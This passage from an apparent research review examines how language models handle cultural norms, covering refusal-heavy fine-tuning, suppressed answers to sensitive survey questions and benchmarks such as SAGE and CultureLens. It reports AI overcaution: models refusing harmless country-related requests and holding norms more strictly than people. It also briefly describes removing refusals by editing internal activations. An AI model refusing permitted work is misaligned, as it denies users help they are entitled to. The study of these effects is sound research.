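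An attempt to correct the problem combined 658 trap examples with 2,432 answers based on the World Values Survey and 24 direct questions. Accuracy in English rose to 78.1%, above its original level, while unsafe replies stayed low at 23.3%. The improvement was smaller in Spanish, where unsafe replies fell from 65.0% to 39.5%.

He and colleagues credit the beliefs and values in the survey data, but simpler explanations are possible. The 24 direct questions may have restored the model's ability to answer yes or no. The survey examples may have helped just because they contained answers instead of refusals, which would have trained the model not to refuse whenever a country is mentioned. Training another copy on ordinary questions with no cultural content would have tested this.

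The bigger uncertainty is what the models learned from the trap examples. The researchers excluded training requests that closely resembled the test, and 658 examples can't cover all 2,021 taboos. The models may have learned to use taboos they already knew, or they may have learned to refuse more requests that mention a foreign country. CulShield can't distinguish these explanations because its harmless items are all yes/no questions, so none tests whether the trained model would still help with a harmless request, such as choosing a green hat for a Saudi friend.

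Even without such training, some models are already stricter than people. According to *Whose Norms?* (2026), models hold to symbolic gift norms more than people do, and treat public courtesy as binding where people would let someone put their own comfort first. Adding more refusals could easily make this worse.

### Answers that safety training holds back

Refusals can also hide cultural knowledge. Zahraei and colleagues tested 26 models on 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index, covering 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They labeled 29 questions as sensitive because safety training often targets topics such as homosexuality and domestic violence. Models that had completed their training refused 23.9% of these questions, compared with 12.4% of 47 harmless ones.

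A refusal still leaves a trace of the answer the model might have given. When a model begins to write "I cannot answer", it also assigns some probability to each number on the answer scale. Zahraei and colleagues rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1 and took the average as the implied answer. They scored it as follows:

*score = 1 − |implied answer − survey average| ÷ (highest option − lowest option)*

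On a scale from 1 to 4, an implied answer of 2.3 scores 0.9 if the survey average is 2.0. For the sensitive questions, implied answers scored 0.025 higher on average when models refused a question than when they answered it. Zahraei and colleagues call this the alignment veto because the model seems to have formed a reasonable answer that its safety training blocks.

That difference is less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale, and it disappeared when the researchers widened the sensitive group to 222 questions. The result is therefore better evidence that models that refused to answer had some relevant knowledge than that their hidden answers were more accurate.

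Changing the models' internal numbers gave more direct evidence. Subtracting or adding a pattern associated with refusal moved Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate from 0% to 100% on a set of 20 items. Tulu 3 answered some questions for one country but refused them for another. When internal numbers from the answered case were copied into the refused one, the model answered in 42 of 48 cases. Refusals can therefore be lifted, but the new answers may partly reflect the country that the numbers came from.

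The later stages of training seem to add most of the refusals. OLMo 3, with 32 billion weights, refused 9% of sensitive questions after fine-tuning on example answers, 19% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 36% after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check. The score for the answers it did give rose from 0.60 to 0.67 and stayed there, so the extra refusals don't seem to come from a loss of knowledge.

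Sensitive questions also raised the refusal rate more in the larger OLMo model, by 25 percentage points over harmless questions, compared with 10 points in the version with 7 billion weights. But Zahraei and colleagues found no significant relationship with size across 17 models, so this pattern may be peculiar to OLMo. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions slightly less often than harmless ones and had the highest accuracy on them, which suggests that safety training need not make models withhold answers to sensitive questions.

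The measured refusal rates are somewhat too high, because the model used to identify refusals often misclassified hedged answers as refusals. People checked 500 of the responses it had labeled as refusals and found that 27% contained an answer. Correcting for this lowered the average difference between sensitive and harmless questions across all 26 models from 7.3 to 6.2 points.

Zahraei and colleagues attribute failures on 11 of the 29 sensitive questions to suppression and on 9 to bias in what the models had learned. The biased answers were mostly about gender equality, a topic on which the models answered readily but inaccurately. Asking how an average person from the country would respond, instead of asking the model to answer as that person, cut refusals of sensitive questions from 24% to 18%. Rewording can get a model to give an answer it would otherwise suppress, but it can't correct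 a biased answer. To do that, a developer would have to supply better information or train the model on it. Putting the survey result in the prompt might help with both suppression and bias, since the model would only have to report a figure, but the researchers didn't test this.

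## Does higher accuracy with supplied knowledge show cultural understanding?

A correct answer after reading an explanation shows only that a model can use the explanation. In SAGE, explaining the concept raised GPT-4o's accuracy in Chinese from 41% to 91%. Guo and colleagues infer that models often already had the cultural knowledge but failed to apply it. Models do sometimes fail in this way, but SAGE doesn't support that inference. Researchers also disagree about whether cultural understanding requires stored knowledge.

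### The argument from SAGE

The argument has four steps:

1. Models usually misread a scenario when the prompt leaves the concept unexplained.
2. Most of them read it correctly once the prompt explains the concept in detail.
3. They could do this only if they already had the relevant knowledge.
4. Models therefore often have the knowledge but fail to retrieve and apply it.

Guo and colleagues' conclusion depends on the third step, which they don't state. It is the weak step because the explanation already contains the knowledge needed to answer. Someone who had never heard of *yuan* could read a paragraph about it and then answer a question about a wedding scene.

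How much a success reveals depends on how often a model would succeed without prior knowledge. Suppose a model knows half the concepts in a test and, given explanations, answers correctly on 95% of those. If it also answers correctly on 90% of the concepts it doesn't know, the probability that it already knew a concept, given a correct answer, is

*(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 51%*

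That is barely above the starting 50%. If the model answered correctly on only 20% of the unfamiliar concepts, the figure would be 83%. So the better a model is at using explanations, the less we can infer from its correct answers about what it knew beforehand.

CultureLens gives direct evidence that models can apply a statement they had not learned. When the models were given a norm that contradicted a country's actual custom, about three quarters of Llama's and Gemma's suitable answers became unsuitable. The models may have learned the behaviour as a custom of another country, but they are very unlikely to have learned it as the custom of the country in the prompt.

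Guo and colleagues explain the gains differently for different models. In an appendix, they suggest that the Qwen models, which gained the most, may lack grounding in global cultural concepts but respond well to guidance. If so, these models were missing the knowledge rather than failing to use it.

Miao and colleagues provide better evidence that models have cultural knowledge they don't use unless prompted. The models they tested chose units of measurement more accurately when told to work out the user's background first. That instruction contained no facts about countries or units, so the models must have supplied them. SAGE's explanations contain many facts, so its results could come from unused knowledge, from reading the explanations, or from a mixture that varies by model.

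### A test that would separate the explanations

A researcher could first ask the model, in a separate conversation, to define each concept, and have experts grade the definitions. The model would then answer each scenario four times, each in a fresh conversation: with no added text, with an irrelevant text, with a true explanation of the concept, and with a false one. The three texts would be about the same length. For questions the model gets wrong with no added text, the table shows the results to expect if only one explanation of the accuracy gains were correct.

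| | Unused knowledge | Learning from the text | Form of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | usually right | usually wrong | right or wrong |
| Irrelevant text | no gain | no gain | gain |
| True explanation | gain on concepts the model can define | gain on all concepts | same gain as irrelevant text |
| False explanation | some resistance | the model follows it | same gain as irrelevant text |

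Real results would probably be mixed, but the test could still separate the sources of the gain. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly with no text, 50 with an irrelevant text and 90 with a true explanation. About 10 of the 50 points gained come from the form of the prompt. If the model could define the concept in 35 of the other 40 cases, knowledge it had but didn't use could account for most of the gain. If it could define the concept in only 5, it must have got most of what it needed from the explanation.

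If a model rejects a false explanation of a country's norms, that suggests it has knowledge of the real ones. But following the explanation doesn't show that the model lacks this knowledge, since Llama and Gemma usually followed false norms even where they had given suitable advice when told only the country's name.

A model can define a concept correctly and still fail to apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models could define and use 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. Their definitions were right 94% of the time. But when a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the tasks that involved producing or editing an example, and misjudged roughly 28% of the examples it was shown, where guessing would misjudge 50%. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme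 scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that definitions are a good test for people because of how people misunderstand things. Hardly anyone who can define a haiku fails to recognise one, for example. Nobody has shown that models misunderstand things in the same way. The models they tested were from 2024 and early 2025 and none of the concepts was cultural, so the rates may be very different for current models and customs. But a model might still be able to recite a correct definition without being able to use it.

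A fifth condition that included the model's own definition of the concept in the prompt would help. If this raised accuracy as much as the experts' explanation did, the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to be told which concept applied.

CultureLens is the closest published version of this test, though it uses advice based on the country's name alone in place of the definition and includes no irrelevant text. Arif and colleagues found that models' ability to give suitable advice from the country's name alone predicted resistance to a false norm well. Success when given a true norm but no country predicted that resistance only weakly in Llama and not measurably in Gemma or Qwen. Knowing a country's customs and using a stated norm therefore seem to be largely separate abilities, and a test that supplies the norm mainly measures the ability to use it.

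### Is a good reference enough?

For many purposes, the ability to apply supplied knowledge may be enough. A careful visitor to Indonesia who checks a guide before a birthday party will behave well, and the host has no reason to care whether the visitor remembered the custom or looked it up. Similarly, we don't usually think less of a doctor for checking a dose. On this view, a system that finds reliable information and applies it correctly is culturally competent, whether or not its weights contain that information.

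Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, give this view some practical support, although they reject the idea that facts can capture a culture. They point out that companies adapted software for users in other countries long before machine translation worked well. A shopping assistant that must avoid food forbidden by a buyer's religion needs accurate information about one subject for a known group of users, not general cultural competence. They call this goal "localization" and argue that the term describes much current work better than "cultural understanding".

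Comparing the model to a visitor with a guide assumes that the model applies the supplied knowledge well. Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025) doubt this in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*, because models given the exact rule still judged NormAd's stories less accurately than people did. Newer models may have closed that gap. A more lasting difference is that a visitor can tell from the host's face that the guide was wrong.

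Others object that knowing facts about a culture is different from being fluent in it. In *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation*, Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues (2026) adapt three models of how people learn to deal with other cultures, leaving out motives and feelings and keeping only behaviour that an observer could find in a text. The result has three levels: awareness means having accurate information, sensitivity means presenting it respectfully, and competence means adapting as a conversation develops.

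Nejadgholi and colleagues give the example of a user from Japan who wants help apologising to an older colleague for a mistake at work. An aware model has the information that Japanese workplaces value formality. If it presents this as a rule for every office and generation, it turns a fair generalisation into a stereotype, so accurate knowledge can do harm at the next level. A competent model would also change its advice if the user then mentioned something that made the usual approach unsuitable. Nejadgholi and colleagues classify BLEnD as a test of awareness only, and a high score on it, with or without retrieval, is not evidence of the other two levels.

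Several findings support the distinction between cultural knowledge and cultural understanding. Plum and colleagues cite a study in which models had memorised proverbs but often couldn't interpret them in context. Bagheri Nezhad cites another in which strong models struggled with conversational style and with questions that have no single right answer. In the Google study, retrieval didn't improve the story ratings.

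These results don't rule out that supplied text could give a model fluency. A model could retrieve a reference such as a guide to apologising to a senior colleague in Japan. But nobody can write a response in advance to something the user reveals halfway through a conversation, so the third level is the better test of whether references are enough. Language complicates any such test because, as *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) warns, a lower score in one language can come from weak cultural competence, the properties of the language, or a mix of the two that researchers can't separate.

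### The octopus and the new islanders

A third position is that understanding consists in noticing that cultures differ and finding out how. Saha, Pandey and Choudhury argue for this in *Meta-Cultural Competence* (2025) by extending a thought experiment from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020). Two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages without seeing what the words refer to. When it cuts the cable and impersonates one of them, its small talk is convincing, but it can't give useful help when the other person is attacked by a bear.

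Saha and colleagues put several pairs of friends on the islands, each pair with its own shared past and way of talking. The octopus learns to imitate the pairs it has overheard. Then another shipwreck separates a new pair, and one of them asks to speak to the other. The octopus has four options:

- It can say that the friend isn't there, which amounts to refusing service to anyone unfamiliar.
- It can answer in the style of the pairs it knows. The newcomer will soon find the replies incoherent, much as users from poorly covered cultures receive invented answers.
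- It can reconnect the cable at fixed intervals and listen. Saha and colleagues compare this to fine-tuning on cultural data and to retrieval, which help only with cultures that somebody has already collected.
- It can notice that the pattern has changed, keep the conversation going, and learn the new pattern from as few messages as possible.

They want AI systems to do the last of these, mainly because cultures have a long tail. People belong to many groups at once, by region, age, religion, work and so on, so almost everyone belongs to some group that no dataset covers well. They accept that relying on collected knowledge may be practical for now, but call it short-sighted because it won't scale.

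They also propose a way to measure whether a model registers that customs vary. About two thirds of countries drive on the right and one third on the left. A model asked which side people drive on, with no country named, should therefore be uncertain, and naming Kenya should remove most of the uncertainty. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

*uncertainty = −Σ p × log₂ p*

where *p* is the probability of each answer. For driving, it is 0.92 when the country is unknown and 0 when it is known.

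Saha and colleagues tested whether naming a country makes Llama-3.1-8B less uncertain, using 25 questions about each of five countries. Uncertainty fell for 48% of the questions about India and the United States, 40% for China and Kenya, and 24% for Iran. If the name had no systematic effect, we would expect about half. With so few questions, only the result for Iran is clearly different from chance, and naming Iran made the model less certain on average. The measure also does not account for whether the answer is right, so a model that became more confident in wrong answers about Kenya would still pass the test.

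Other studies also suggest that models assume a culture when none is specified. When Miao and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-32B a question with no earlier conversation and asked where the user was from, it named the United States 94% of the time. The smaller 8-billion-parameter version declined to guess, which was the better answer. In CultureLens, advice was suitable more often for five English-speaking countries than for the rest. The gap was 22 to 26 percentage points when the prompt named no country, and 7 to 9 points when it named one.

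A chatbot that doesn't know something about a culture can ask, as Saha and colleagues recommend. Nejadgholi and colleagues note that researchers have paid little attention to whether models seek missing information before answering. SAGE could provide some evidence, since its templates for answer options include polite questions, such as asking what a symbol means in the other person's culture. A model that chose such an option could do well without knowing the concept.

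Asking the user only works if the user knows the answer. Someone who picks out a green hat for a Chinese friend without knowing about the taboo can't tell the model about it. The model then needs either stored knowledge or a good reference, and the third position depends on the first.

### Talk about a culture

Zhou and colleagues make the more basic objection that lists of facts misdescribe culture. Many people in the American Midwest call a fizzy drink "pop" where others say "soda", so saying "pop" marks a speaker as Midwestern. Once people notice this, the belief that Midwesterners say "pop" becomes part of the culture too, and people can joke about it, exaggerate it or use it to claim an identity. Posts about culture record beliefs like this one, so a database built largely from TikTok comments about culture shock, such as CultureBank, mainly describes how the people who post see others.

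Zhou and colleagues conclude that such collections can only capture stereotypes. They use "stereotype" in the linguist's sense of a feature that people comment on, and such a stereotype can be true. Midwesterners do say "pop", for example. The objection is also weaker against BLEnD, whose contributors answered questions about daily life where they live. It still partly applies, because the meaning of a custom depends on who follows it and with whom, and a single entry in a list can't capture that. For example, Zhou and colleagues cite research on Asian American high-school students who used a "foreign" way of speaking both to accommodate immigrant parents and to mock classmates.

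Researchers who build these datasets often acknowledge the problem. Zhou and colleagues reviewed the limitations stated in 57 papers from 2022 to 2024. They found that 40% of the papers listed covering too few cultures, 28% listed missing variation within groups, and 12% listed using data that did not reflect how cultures change over time.

### Where the positions disagree

The four positions differ most clearly on customs that no source lists, on disagreements within a country and on practices that have changed.

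| Position | Unlisted custom | Disagreement within a country | Changed practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good references are enough | the model fails until someone adds the custom | the model does well if the source records the disagreement | the model is right once an editor updates the source |
| Facts are not fluency | a fluent model can still respond tactfully | a model with only facts states the majority view as a rule | a model with only facts repeats the old custom even after the user corrects it |
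| Noticing and finding out | a competent model says it is unsure and asks | a competent model gives weight to several answers | a competent model learns of the change from the user |
| Lists misdescribe culture | longer lists still miss what nobody talks about | any single entry misses what the disagreement means to people | lists keep an image after the practice behind it has faded |

The most relevant evidence on unlisted customs comes from *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions* (2026), which tested six open models in simulated social encounters from five cultures. The models had to infer the norms from how the encounters went. Giving them a memory of past encounters helped, and updating it after a whole session worked better than after every turn. This favours the third position, since the models improved without a list. But smaller models inferred norms and then didn't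 act on them, which fits the second position.

Fine-tuning in CultureLens also helped with countries that were missing from the training data. Training on advice for 67 countries raised the share of suitable advice for eight other countries by 7 points in Llama, 8 in Gemma and 4 in Qwen. For new scenarios from the training countries, the gains were 12, 10 and 5 points. Most of the gain therefore can't have come from facts about particular countries. The models may have learned to give more specific advice, or to apply customs from similar countries, which would be risky where those customs differ.

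Plum and colleagues describe a question from CulturalBench about the utensils people use in China. Chopsticks and spoons are both right, depending on the meal, but models tend to answer only "chopsticks". A better reference could correct that answer, but it would help less with the kind of disagreement Zhou and colleagues describe, in which two Mexican American students argue over whose Spanish is good enough. A database could record that Spanish matters to Mexican identity, and both students would agree, but they would still disagree about who gets to claim that identity.

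Direct evidence on changed practices is scarce, because these studies don't test models on a custom before and after it changed. Studies of recent news suggest that updating a retrieval store works well, which supports the first position, provided that someone notices the change. Zhou and colleagues give an example of a change that an editor could easily miss. People still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers as unpretentious and fond of sport, an image that grew out of the city's industrial working class, although many residents now work in health care or higher education. Because the description is still common, an online check would seem to confirm it.

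According to the third position, the model should learn of a change in a norm from the user instead. Llama and Gemma would probably accept "people here open gifts immediately now", but they also accept most false norms, so their agreement wouldn't show that they had learned anything. To tell a real change from a mistake, a model would have to get evidence from the user or find a recent source.
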